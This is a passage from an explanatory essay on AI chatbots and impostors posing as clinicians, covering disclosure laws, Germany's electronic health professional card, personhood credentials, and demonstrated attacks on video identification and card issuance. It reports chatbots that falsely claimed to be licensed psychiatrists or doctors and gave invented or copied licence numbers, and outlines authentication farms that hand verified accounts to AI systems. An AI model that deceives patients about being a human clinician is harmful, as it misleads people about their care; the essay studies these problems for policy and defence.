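Pennsylvania had to interpret an older statute broadly to apply it to a chatbot. AB 489 removes most of that difficulty because it holds the developer and the deployer responsible for what the chatbot says. A reply like the one King received would probably violate AB 489 even with a disclaimer on the same screen.

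Other states have gone further in mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of 10 November 2026, but these bans differ in kind. Nevada forbids companies to present an AI system as able to provide mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and also limits how therapists may use AI. Such laws clearly target chatbots that pose as psychiatrists, but mostly not those that pose as dermatologists.

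Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Fines for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A duty to disclose offers less protection than it seems to in a case like this one. Character.AI says it already puts a notice in every chat. If that notice is as prominent as the company maintains, it might satisfy the European rule even while the character claims to be a psychiatrist. California's law targets the false claim itself, which King's conversation showed to be dangerous. Under a New York bill, as Dechert describes it, operators could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot,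 and violations would cost up to $15,000 a day. The state Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly.

### What a missing label tells the patient

All these laws act on the operator and give the patient nothing to check. A patient can believe a notice that the other party is an AI, since few humans would pretend to be software. If there is no notice, the other party is either a person or an AI system whose operator is breaking the law.

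How much a missing label should reassure patients depends on how many operators comply. Suppose one in ten of the online clinicians patients meet is an AI system, and the law gets 95% of those systems to identify themselves. In 1,000 consultations, patients would meet 900 humans and 100 AIs, and 95 of the AIs would be labelled. Of the 905 clinicians without a label, 900, or 99.4%, would be human.

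That is well above the 94% that patients would reach under the same assumption if they judged the replies themselves as accurately as the participants in the study by Nov and colleagues. A labelling law would match that 94% only if about half of the AI systems complied. If none did, a missing label would be no evidence that the clinician was human.

The case for simple rules is strong if most AI systems that pose as clinicians belong to companies a regulator can find, as the known examples do. Pennsylvania served Character Technologies at its street address in Redwood City and through its registered agent in Delaware. The products that Spotlight PA tested are popular and easy to find. According to the petition, King's investigation took one free account and one conversation. By comparison, a cryptographic scheme would require issuing credentials to doctors, persuading platforms to ask for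 them and teaching patients what they mean. The simple rules also require nothing of patients, such as an iris scan, app or identity document, and they exclude nobody.

I would not lean too hard on the word "most", a cautious regulator might say, because nobody has counted.

Cases reach a court or a newspaper only when somebody can identify the operator, so they don't show the true proportion. A fraudster who runs a fake clinic from abroad under a borrowed name has no reason to label its AI, and the threat of a fine does little if no board can find the person responsible. As more legitimate companies comply, a growing share of the remaining unlabelled AI systems will be ones built to deceive. The 99.4% in the example would then be accurate on average but least reliable for the patients whom fraudsters target.

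Enforcement is slow even against a company with a known address. Five months after Pennsylvania sued, Character Technologies was bankrupt and the states were still asking for the removal of characters that pose as doctors. Bot Mutiny quotes their complaint that the company's limits on chats with minors are voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". The company or a purchaser could presumably also drop its disclaimers wherever no law requires them.

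"Emilie" was also an easy target because it made a false statement in writing that the state could check against its own records. If a telehealth company put a real employee's name and licence number on an account and let software write the replies, an investigator who repeated King's conversation would look up the number and find a doctor in good standing.

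## Electronic licence cards for health professionals

A licence lookup catches chatbots like "Emilie" that invent a number, but not impostors who copy a real one. Think Global Health, an online magazine on health policy, reports that the broadcaster NBC Washington found a chatbot that claimed to be a real doctor and gave a real physician's California licence number. German doctors carry a chip card with a secret key inside, which is harder to copy than a licence number.

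### Deepfakes of real doctors

Impostors can copy faces and voices as well as numbers. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) describes how somebody altered conference footage of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool. In the altered footage he appeared to talk about the menopause, which is not his field, and recommend a probiotic. He had never used TikTok and learned he was on it from a colleague in August 2025. The most popular clip drew more than 365,000 views. A friend's wife nearly believed it until her daughter said it was a fake.

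TikTok first told the university that the videos broke no rules, then made them less visible. It banned the account only after Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote to the company. Full Fact also found apparent deepfakes of other doctors and academics on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reported in September 2026 that similar advertisements were costing Canadian patients money, and that there was still no clear way to get them removed.

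These fakes were recorded advertisements, so they are weak evidence about live consultations. But the recordings needed to make a live fake are easy to find. Think Global Health points out that telemedicine platforms often record calls, and that voice-cloning tools need only minutes of audio. If a fake Taylor-Robinson appeared on a video call, a suspicious patient who searched the medical register would presumably find the real one's entry and trust the fake more.

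The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* argues that health institutions need to verify professional identity as well as remove false content. Germany had built a way to verify professional identity before deepfakes became common.

### How Germany issues the card

The electronic health professional card, or eHBA, looks like a bank card with a photo. By law, Germany's state medical chambers, the professional bodies for doctors, issue it to their members. Approved companies called trust service providers make the cards and run the systems for checking them.

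*Der elektronische Arztausweis* (2020), published in Bayerisches Ärzteblatt, the journal of Bavaria's medical chamber, describes how a doctor gets an electronic licence card. She chooses a provider and transfers her details from the chamber's membership records into the application. She takes the signed form to an identification point, such as a post office, where staff check her passport or identity card. The chamber then confirms that she is still a member and still a doctor, and allows the provider to make the card. The provider posts the card and its PIN separately, and activates the card only after she has set her own PIN and confirmed that the card has arrived.

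A post office clerk checks the applicant's identity in person, and the chamber, which need not see the applicant, checks that this person is a licensed doctor. The card's reliability therefore depends on how securely the two checks are linked.

Other professions follow a similar route. Midwives, physiotherapists and others without a medical degree apply to a joint register of the German states, which is part of the district government in Münster (eGBR, 2025). For two groups of pharmacy staff, the provider D-Trust confirms the applicant's identity, and gematik, the company responsible for Germany's digital health network, checks the entitlement (gematik, *Ausgabe von Heilberufsausweisen (HBA) an Pharmazieingenieure und Apothekerassistenten*, 2026).

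According to TeleSec, one of the providers, the card carries certificates for logging in, encrypting and decrypting data, and creating qualified electronic signatures. A qualified signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one, and doctors use it for electronic prescriptions, sick notes and letters. DeutschesApothekenPortal, an information site for pharmacists, lists the personal data on the card as the holder's name, title and profession, the body that confirmed the profession, and the Telematik-ID, a number that identifies the holder in the health network.

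### How a signature proves that the card is there

Each certificate belongs to a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip. The public key is in the certificate, which the provider has signed and which anyone may read. To find out whether a genuine card is at the other end of a connection, a verifier goes through five steps:

1. The verifier picks a long random number that it has never used before, the challenge, and sends it to the card.
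2. The holder types her PIN, and the card signs the challenge with its private key.
3. The verifier uses the public key to check that the signature matches the challenge.
4. The verifier checks the provider's own signature on the certificate, which links the public key to a named doctor.
5. The verifier checks the provider's revocation list, or asks its server, to make sure that nobody has reported the card lost or withdrawn it.

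The challenge has to be fresh because otherwise an eavesdropper could record yesterday's signature and send it again today.

This example uses small numbers to show how the third step works in RSA, which older German cards used. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the challenge is 4. The card computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as its signature. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the challenge.

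Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real cards replaced 33 with a number of about 617 digits, which no publicly known method can split in a useful time. Newer cards use elliptic curves, which involve different mathematics but still pair a public key with a private one.

A deepfake can reproduce a doctor's face, voice and licence number, but it cannot reproduce her card's response to a newly generated number.

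### A telehealth login, claim by claim

Bayerisches Ärzteblatt says the card can replace weaker logins on the portals of medical chambers and doctors' networks. A telehealth platform could presumably use it the same way. An eye doctor starting an evening shift would put her card in the reader and type her PIN, and the platform would run the five steps and open her patient list. The table shows what this login would establish.

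| Claim | Does the login support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity at enrolment | Yes, if the identity check was sound | Someone presented an identity document before the provider made the card |
| Uniqueness | Largely | The card names one registered doctor, so a second card should lead back to the same person |
| Holder binding | Partly | Whoever has the card and knows the PIN can log in |
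| Presence | Only at the moment of login | The doctor can walk away once the session is open |
| Licence | Yes, if the records are current | The chamber confirmed it, but somebody must revoke the card if she loses the right to practise |
| Authorship | No | The card signs a number and has no connection to what the patient reads or hears |

The card would have made impersonation at Brightside somewhat harder, since Randolph's wife would have needed the physical card as well as a login. It would also have stopped a chatbot like the one in California, whose operator had copied or generated a real licence number but had no matching key.

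A doctor's electronic signature on a medical document shows that somebody used her card and PIN to approve exactly that text, and it makes her legally answerable for it. It does not show that she wrote or read the document, and an AI system may have written every word. The card allows batch signing, in which one PIN entry signs several documents, and "comfort signing", in which the doctor enters the PIN once and can then trigger each further signature with something as simple as a double-click.

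### What reaches the patient

The patient does not see the card check. *Der elektronische Heilberufsausweis*, from the state dental chamber of Baden-Württemberg (LZK BW), says that health professionals can use the card's functions only inside the German health system's closed online network. The platform may pass on the result to the patient as a name and a green tick, but a fraudulent platform can display the same tick without checking anything.

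Regulation of the platform fills part of this gap. According to *Mehr Datenschutz für Videodienste* (2022), video services used to treat patients under Germany's statutory insurance have needed an independent certificate of IT security and data protection since January 2023. The certificate should make it harder for outsiders to listen in, but it does not show whether the doctor on the screen is the one who logged in.

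In principle, the patient's phone could verify the card. It would send its own challenge through the video service, receive the card's signature and check it against the provider's public records. The patient would then no longer have to rely on the platform to confirm the licence. This is inferred from what the cryptography allows and does not describe a German service.

Such a design would also need to stop an impostor on a call from passing the patient's challenge to a real doctor who is logging in elsewhere, then sending her card's answer back to the patient. The usual defence is to include the names of the service and the session in the signed message, so that the answer is valid only there. This works only if the doctor doesn't cooperate with the impostor.

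### Cards for people who had no right to them

In December 2019, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that they had been able to order other people's cards. Stronger cryptography would not have fixed this weakness.

The German federal government's *Schwachstellen bei der Ausgabe von elektronischen Ausweisen und Komponenten der Telematikinfrastruktur* (2020), an answer to questions from Green members of parliament, reports that the club's members had obtained a health professional card, a card that identifies a medical practice, a patient's insurance card and a device for connecting a practice to the network. At one provider, 168 doctors' applications for cards had also been accessible online for a time. The club had attacked the ordering process rather than the chips. An impostor with a wrongly issued card would pass all five steps of the signature check,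 because the key and the certificate would be genuine.

Providers switched off the identification methods in question on the day the club informed them or the day after, and the authorities quickly stopped issuing doctors' and practice cards until the faults had been fixed. The government's explanation of how the faults had persisted is less reassuring. Accredited assessors had examined and approved the identification methods. Gematik had also vetted the providers, but its criteria did not cover how people applied for and received cards, because the issuers were responsible for that.

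In March 2020 the Bundesregierung's *Gewährleistung der Datenhoheit von Versicherten in der Telematikinfrastruktur* reported that the only known cases of misuse of the gap were the club's demonstrations, in which the rightful holders had agreed to take part. For cards issued by a potentially unsafe method, checkers had tested whether the details were plausible and, in cases of doubt, confirmed that the card had reached the right person. This was less thorough than identifying every holder again. But there was little to find, because fewer than 1,000 cards of the current type were in use and nearly all of their holders had identified themselves through the post office.

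The stakes were also low because the network did not yet hold treatment records. It now carries prescriptions and patient files, so a wrongly issued card would be much more valuable.

### Video identification and a little watercolour

Going to a post office is inconvenient, and by 2020 providers could also let doctors identify themselves by video. The applicant holds an identity document up to a camera, and an operator or a program has to decide whether both the document and the person are genuine.

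In August 2022, *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022) reported that the security researcher Martin Tschirsich had defeated six video identification services. He used open-source software and red watercolour to combine several video sources into one convincing picture, which fooled both human operators and automated checks. He then opened a volunteer's health record and could read prescriptions, diagnoses and treatment documents. The same method could in principle have opened the records of any of the 73 million people with statutory health insurance.

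Tschirsich had posed as a patient, but someone posing as a doctor could also pass such a check. The club judged that an interested hobbyist could repeat the attack with little effort. It stressed that the attack needed no polished deepfake, and video tools have improved a good deal since.

Gematik banned video identification from the health network within days. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complained that a blanket ban without notice had punished every supplier and forced patients to visit a post office or their insurer's branch. Bitkom was right about the inconvenience, but nobody had noticed the attacks until Tschirsich announced them, so gematik had no obvious way to tell which suppliers were safe.

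The rules have since become more centralized and more specific. In November 2025 gematik (2025), in agreement with the federal cybersecurity office, published a list of identification methods that meet the network's high level of assurance. Patients also have a new remote option, which heise online's *eHealth* describes as a biometric alternative now that health services may no longer use classic video identification. The phone reads the chip in an identity card and adds an automated video check. According to heise online's *Majority of health insurers offer extended video identification*, about 80% of statutory insurers could offer it from 25 March 2026.

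Reading the chip provides strong evidence that the document is genuine, because watercolour can't alter signed data, but checking that the person is genuine still depends on the camera.

Tschirsich and Bianca Kastl demonstrated further flaws in the electronic patient record in December 2024, as heise online's *38C3* reported. A year later, Kastl told the club's congress that problems with identity and authentication persisted, according to heise online's *39C3*.

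### Signing and proofing in the United States

The United States has no national licence card of this kind. State boards publish their registers, and platforms, insurers and employers check clinicians against them. Some now buy identity checks as well. Biometric Update's *Healthcare builds new identity infrastructure as fraud and interoperability pressures grow* mentions a joint service from ID.me and Verisys that helps Medicaid agencies verify the identity of health care providers. In each case the organisation checks the clinician, and the patient again has to trust the result.

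The closest American counterpart to the German signature applies to controlled drugs such as opioids. Under the Drug Enforcement Administration's rules, a clinician who prescribes them electronically must first pass an identity check, then sign with two of the following: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a separate device that generates codes), and a biometric (such as a fingerprint). She may not share the password or device with anyone.

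This is better evidence of presence than a login at the start of a shift, because the clinician has to use both factors when she signs. But it covers only one moment of the consultation, and the patient with the red eye, who would probably need antibiotic drops at most, would not need a prescription signed this way. The rules also let an assistant prepare the prescription for the clinician to approve. They were written with human assistants in mind, but the signature would look the same if software had prepared the prescription and suggested the diagnosis.

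The main American reference for the initial identity check is SP 800-63-4, the 2025 revision of the federal guidelines on digital identity, published by the standards institute NIST. The volume on identity proofing, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, sets three assurance levels, the highest of which requires applicants to appear on site before trained staff. NIST also lists video injection among the threats to remote proofing. In this attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video, possibly a deepfake, directly into the system. A liveness check that looks for a mask or a printed photo in front of the lens may miss it.

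iProov (2025), a company that sells defences against such attacks, summarises the requirements for the middle level. Organisations that check people remotely without a live agent must test for masks and photos, and must also analyse the images for signs of AI generation. Given the error rates that Barrington and colleagues measured for video detectors, that analysis can hardly carry the whole burden. Even a perfect check would establish only who enrolled, and months may pass between enrolment and a consultation.

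### The European wallet at the end of 2026

A licence credential on a clinician's phone could give patients more direct proof that the clinician is licensed. It could be stored in a European Union digital identity wallet. As of 5 December 2026, member states had less than three weeks left to provide these wallets.

Besides an identity, a wallet can hold electronic attestations, which are signed statements about the holder. The regulation lists professional qualifications, titles and licences among the facts that approved providers must be able to check against official registers at the holder's request. A German or French doctor should therefore be legally able to get a credential on her phone based on her entry in the medical register. But the regulation does not oblige medical chambers to issue one, so doctors may have wallets by the new year without licence credentials in them.

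The regulation also provides for one person's wallet to authenticate another's and receive attestations from it. If national wallets supported this over a video call, the patient could check the doctor's licence without relying on the platform. A wallet can also disclose some facts and withhold others, which the German card was not built to do.

### What the card costs clinicians

A doctor who uses the card gives up anonymity. Her name is on it, and her Telematik-ID stays the same wherever she logs in, so two platforms could compare records and learn when she had worked for each. Many patients would call that accountability, but it is a serious drawback for a doctor who fears harassment, for example because she provides abortions.

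D-Trust (2025) listed the card for doctors at €500 including tax. For health professionals without a medical degree, FIM-Portal's *Elektronischer Heilberufs- und Berufeausweis/Berufsausweis* lists an administrative fee of €40 on top of the provider's charges. In 2020, the card cost about €8 a month, and Bavarian doctors in the statutory system could reclaim half of that.

Cards also become outdated. Hagenloh (2025) warned Bavarian doctors that cards limited to older RSA keys would stop working at the end of 2025, and that anyone who missed the exchange would be unable to sign electronic prescriptions or sick notes. More than 50,000 cards were still waiting for replacement when gematik moved the deadline to mid-2026, according to Particle.news' *Gematik Delays eHBA Upgrade to 2026*. A patient-facing check would have to handle such episodes, when a legitimate doctor may suddenly have no valid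 card.

Other people can't get a card. The scheme is meant for licensed professionals, so FIM-Portal requires applicants to produce a professional licence. This excludes doctors who trained abroad and are waiting for German recognition, crisis-line volunteers, and recovered patients who counsel others, though some of them are very good at what they do. If platforms began to treat the card as proof of humanity, patients might wrongly conclude that anyone without one was a machine.

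Sharing is harder to rule out. A Gesetze Bayern text of the treaty between the German states requires access through the cards to be personal, and the American rules on controlled drugs are similar. Staff in a busy practice still have good reason to leave a card in the reader for a colleague to use. The Brightside impostor was married to the licence holder, and giving a spouse a card and a six-digit PIN takes no technical skill. A doctor might hesitate, though, because whoever holds the card and PIN can also sign prescriptions in her name.

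## Personhood credentials: proving one is a person without saying who

The German card proves that a doctor is licensed, but it gives her name to everyone who checks it. A personhood credential shows that its holder is human without revealing her name. A crisis-line volunteer who can't get a licence card could have one, and so could a doctor who fears harassment.

Adler and colleagues set out the idea in August 2024. The 32 authors included people from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard, Oxford and digital identity companies. They endorsed no particular system, but they urged governments to invest in trials and suggested that governments might define situations in which people have a right to deal only with other real people. A medical consultation would be an obvious candidate.

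### Issuer, holder and service

The scheme involves an issuer, a holder, and a service that requests proof, such as a forum or a telehealth platform. The holder enrols once, usually keeps the credential on a phone, and can use it with many services. The issuer could be a state that offers one credential to each person with a tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar.

Adler and colleagues require each issuer to give a person only one credential, so the issuer has to check at enrolment whether that person already has one. The issuer must also make credentials expire, or make holders re-authenticate from time to time, because people lend, sell and lose their credentials. Expiry is easier, since it is hard to check that a credential is still with its original holder without learning who that holder is.

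The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity, which means nobody can connect a holder's pseudonyms at different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The issuer should also store as little as possible. For example, it can mark a tax number as used without recording which credential its owner received.

Because the issuer stores so little, it can't tell which credential to cancel when someone loses a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, or credentials that expire quickly so that the holder waits only a short time for a new one. An issuer that replaces lost credentials too readily would let people collect a second one by pretending to have lost the first.

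### A secret on the phone

*BioBind* (2026), a design from November 2026, has a private mode that follows a common pattern for such credentials. Simplified, the pattern has six steps:

1. The holder's phone picks a long random number, the secret, which never leaves the phone.
2. The phone puts the secret through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back. It sends this code, the commitment, to the issuer.
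3. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person with no earlier credential, then signs the commitment or adds it to a public list.
4. When the holder visits a service, the phone hashes the secret together with the service's name. The result is the nullifier.
5. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret whose commitment is on the list, and that the nullifier comes from the same secret.
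6. The service checks the proof, then looks in its own records to see whether the nullifier has appeared before.

Step 5 has to prove both facts together. If the phone proved only that it knew a listed secret, the holder could make up a new nullifier on each visit and pass as a new person.

*ShadowPath* (2026) formally defines such a proof. Given a public statement *x*, a private witness *w* and a relation *R*, the holder convinces the service that *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1 without disclosing *w*. The statement *x* includes the issuer's list, the service's name and the nullifier, and *w* includes the secret.

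A classic proof of this kind, due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the holder's secret is 7. Her public key is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23, which is 13. To prove that she knows the 7, she picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The service replies with a random challenge, say 3. She computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, subtracts 22 (powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic) and sends the answer, 3. The service calculates 2³ = 8, then 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The two match, so the service accepts the proof.

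The service never receives the 7, and the random 4 hides it, because for any other secret, some other random number would have produced the same answer. An impostor who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and so will fail ten times out of 11. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of passing by luck is negligible.

A credential needs a more elaborate proof, because the holder must show that her entry is on a list. The issuer can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single code represents the whole list. For a list of a million entries this takes 20 rounds, so the holder needs only 20 neighbouring codes to show that her entry belongs. She uses them inside the proof, so the service learns that her entry is on the list but not which one it is. *ShadowPath* applies a similar method to cancelled credentials.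 The holder proves that her entry is still valid, so nobody has to ask the issuer, which would reveal that she was using the credential.

### Two services, two numbers

A simplified nullifier shows how a service can recognise a returning visitor even though two services cannot trace that visitor by working together. Suppose a telehealth clinic has the number 15 and a support forum for doctors has the number 89. Instead of using a real hash function, the phone adds the service's number to the doctor's secret number, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. A doctor whose secret is 472 gets (472 + 15)² = 237,169 at the clinic, so her nullifier there is 169.

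| Holder | Secret | Nullifier at the clinic | Nullifier at the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 472 | 169 | 721 |
| Another member | 638 | 409 | 529 |

If the clinic suspends the doctor and she returns under a new username, her phone produces 169 again and the clinic can turn her away. The clinic has 169 and 409 on record, and the forum has 721 and 529. If they compare these records, they still can't tell whether the doctor with number 169 at the clinic is 721 or 529 on the forum.

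With three-digit secrets, the two services could try all thousand possibilities and find the pairs. A real secret might have 256 random bits, which allow more than 10^77 combinations, and a real hash function offers no shortcut for searching them.

The nullifier must also be computed from something only the holder knows. *zk-X509* (2026), which builds private credentials from existing digital certificates, rejects using the certificate's public key for this. Banks and government websites routinely receive that key, so any of them could compute the holder's nullifiers and track her. The design instead uses a signature made with the private key.

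A credential holder is anonymous only among the other people on the issuer's list. If an issuer served only the 12 doctors of one clinic, a proof would show that she was one of those 12. Adler and colleagues also warn that a detail such as the time of issue could reveal who she is, and that websites can recognise visitors by their browsers, which a credential doesn't prevent.

### Can an AI system enrol?

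Adler and colleagues base the scheme on their claim that AI systems can't pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography.

A chatbot cannot walk into a post office with a passport, but enrolment need not involve a visit. Adler and colleagues allow an issuer to rely on a passport because its owner completed the in-person steps when applying for it. The applicant may then only have to show the passport to a camera. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools can fake a selfie with a driving licence. Tschirsich got past Germany's video identification services with a less advanced method that used red watercolour.

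The premise also covers only AI systems acting alone. A human accomplice can enrol and then hand over the phone. A dishonest issuer can add commitments for people who don't exist, and a service could not detect them because the proof shows only that an entry is on the list. The patient therefore relies on the issuer's honesty as well as on the mathematics, and Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits of issuers for this reason.

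### Can an AI system break the cryptography?

In 2024, Adler and colleagues wrote that neither humans nor AI systems had an efficient method for solving certain problems on which cryptography relies, but AI systems have since become good at looking for such methods. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a new attack weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a future standard but not in use.

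A larger result followed on 30 November. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Both standards depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only in theory. At the sizes used in practice, it is far slower than known attacks, and a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that it would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. The group also thought it reasonable to expect improvements.

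*BioBind*'s private mode uses a hash function called Poseidon for commitments and elliptic curves for signatures. It doesn't use lattices, so the November result doesn't affect it. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that quantum computers could threaten both elliptic curves and RSA sooner than many scientists had predicted, though today's machines are too small and error-prone. APNIC's *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) reports near-consensus among experts that the common hash function SHA-256 is safe against quantum computers. That judgement doesn't automatically extend to Poseidon, a newer function built for zero-knowledge proofs.

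In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) argues that AI's ability to find patterns threatens lattice-based cryptography more than hash-based cryptography, because lattices have more patterns to find. He helped invent STARKs, a type of proof built on hash functions, and runs a company that sells the technology, so he has an interest in the answer. He doesn't recommend dropping lattices, but he wants systems whose algorithms can be replaced if one fails.

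Unpublished results are harder to judge. According to *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), American agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, and says that, as far as is known, nobody has "cracked" encryption. The agencies' wording leaves unclear whether the signatures in personhood credentials are affected.

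The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is less alarming for credentials than it sounds. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no switches can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of switches. An OpenAI model disproved this with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

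Credential schemes rely on the more specific assumption that nobody can reverse a particular hash function or forge a particular signature at the sizes in use. An attacker could in principle write the reversal of a hash as a 3-SAT puzzle, but it would have many thousands of switches. A theorem about how running time grows doesn't show that the new algorithm beats guessing on a puzzle of that size. This is an inference from the hypothesis, not a published analysis of credentials.

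A future break in the cryptography would do damage in two ways. First, anyone who could forge the issuer's signature could create as many "people" as they liked until the issuer changed its algorithm. Second, people's past activity could be exposed. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes how an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once the technology allows. Services' records of nullifiers could presumably also be collected now and exploited later. In the *zk-X509* design, someone who worked out a private key from its public key could recompute that holder's nullifiers everywhere and link years of visits. *BioBind* looks safer here because it publishes a hash of the secret rather than a public key.

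Replacing the algorithm could break *BioBind*'s limit of one nullifier per person per application, which holds only if commitments survive any migration to a new system. If everyone had to start again with a new secret, they would also get new nullifiers, and people whom a service had suspended could return.

### A clinician with a personhood credential

Suppose the patient with the red eye asks for such a proof and the provider's phone supplies one. The patient learns that somebody used a credential that an issuer had given to a human being. The proof doesn't name that person or show whether they are a doctor, and it isn't linked to the messages on the screen.

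Of the six claims, the proof supports humanity at enrolment, to the extent that the issuer's check was sound, and uniqueness with that one issuer. For holder binding, it relies on the phone's lock, which a colleague or relative may be able to open. It is poor evidence of presence because it shows at most that the phone was unlocked when the service requested the proof. It provides no evidence of licence or authorship. The licence card establishes more about a doctor, but the personhood credential can cover people who have no card and conceal the names of people who do.

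A personhood credential might still help a real clinician whom a patient has mistaken for an AI. Adler and colleagues describe a man who lost his fluent speech after a medical incident and now speaks on the phone through an AI voice, which companies' filters flag as a scam. A doctor in his position would fail most tests for a human voice but could still pass a credential check.

The nullifier could also help a returning patient. If the platform passed it on, the patient could see that today's consultation used the same credential as last month's, without learning the clinician's name. This is an inference from how nullifiers work, and a match wouldn't prove that the same person was using the credential. If something went wrong, the platform could suspend the credential, but a patient who wanted to sue would need somebody identifiable to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing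 harm by AI agents, that a personhood credential alone doesn't provide that.

### Authentication farms

Adler and colleagues expect a trade in verified accounts if services accept credentials without limits. In what they call "authentication farms", people would verify accounts with their own credentials and then hand the accounts over to AI systems. A similar trade already exists for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When a bot can't solve one, its operator can send the puzzle to a human worker, who solves it for a fraction of a cent. Adler and colleagues also cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

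The proposed remedy is to limit each person to one credential and each credential to a few accounts, so that a farm has to recruit many more people. These limits also make credentials more expensive to buy, because someone who sells their only one gives up their own access.

Since one account can treat hundreds of patients, a telehealth platform could limit consultations as well. It could require a new proof for each one and allow 40 per credential per day, about as many as a busy human could manage. A farm running 10,000 AI consultations a day would then need 250 credentials, and so 250 people willing to supply them. Nobody has tested such a limit on a telehealth platform, and a fraudulent platform wouldn't impose one. The limit also wouldn't protect a patient whose AI consultation used one of those 250 credentials.

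Services can also watch for signs that a credential holder has handed an account over to an AI. Adler and colleagues mention accounts that are active at all hours, but admit that a handover may be hard to detect if the holder signed up properly.

### More than one issuer

A single issuer for everybody would best ensure that each person has only one credential, but it would also have the most power. It could decide who counts as a person online and how they must prove it, and someone who objected to an iris scan or distrusted the government would have no alternative. Losing a credential would also be serious, because there would be nowhere else to get another.

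Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, each allowing one credential per person. People can choose an issuer whose checks they accept, and they can keep two accounts at the same service without anyone being able to connect them. A doctor might want this if she answers patients' questions on a forum and also asks her own questions there about an illness she would rather keep private.

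A fraudster has the same freedom. At a service that accepts three issuers, one person can open three accounts. In the example of the AI clinic, each accomplice could supply three credentials, so the farm would need only 84 people. A platform that suspended an impostor would know only the nullifier from one credential, and she could come back with another. A social network may be able to tolerate that, but a platform that wants to keep out one dangerous clinician needs a name or a licence number.

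Services can tighten the limit on credentials per person by accepting only issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each serve only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer. But this check would link organisations that some holders had deliberately kept separate.

### What 23 people made of the idea

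*Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) is based on interviews with 23 people in October 2024, each lasting about 90 minutes. Ten participants lived in the United States and nearly all the others in Europe. They watched a short video about the credentials, discussed six hypothetical uses, sketched improvements and filled in a survey. Of the group, 87% had a degree and 65% had a background in technology. Even so, one woman preferred email checks to an iris scan, saying, "I don't exactly know how much privacy I have in human tests."

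Participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by non-profit organisations, though some preferred a non-profit for health care. Government identity documents were the most popular basis for a credential in every setting except social media and AI chatbots. Participants disagreed about biometrics. Some regarded a fingerprint or iris scan as less revealing than a face, which street cameras can recognise, but one man said construction work had worn down his father's fingerprints until they were hard to read.

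Participants worried about holder binding without using the term. One pointed out that people who need help setting up a credential may turn to friends or family, who could then use it themselves. Several suggested repeated face or fingerprint checks, some at random intervals. These checks would make lending harder, but they would require more biometric data, and other participants wanted a credential that stored as little as possible.

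Another participant proposed a video interview at enrolment, in which the applicant would show the whole room so the interviewer could check whether anyone was controlling them. This is one of the few ideas in the study that address coercion, but a person under threat could be alone during the interview and still be forced to hand over their phone afterwards.

Ide and Sharma included health care among their hypothetical uses, with a fingerprint and a health insurance card as evidence. A hospital or clinic would check the patient, and nobody asked whether patients would want to check a clinician. The study is useful for learning people's reasons, but 23 interviews about a product that none of the participants had to use can't show how many patients would use it.

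### Objections on civil-liberties grounds

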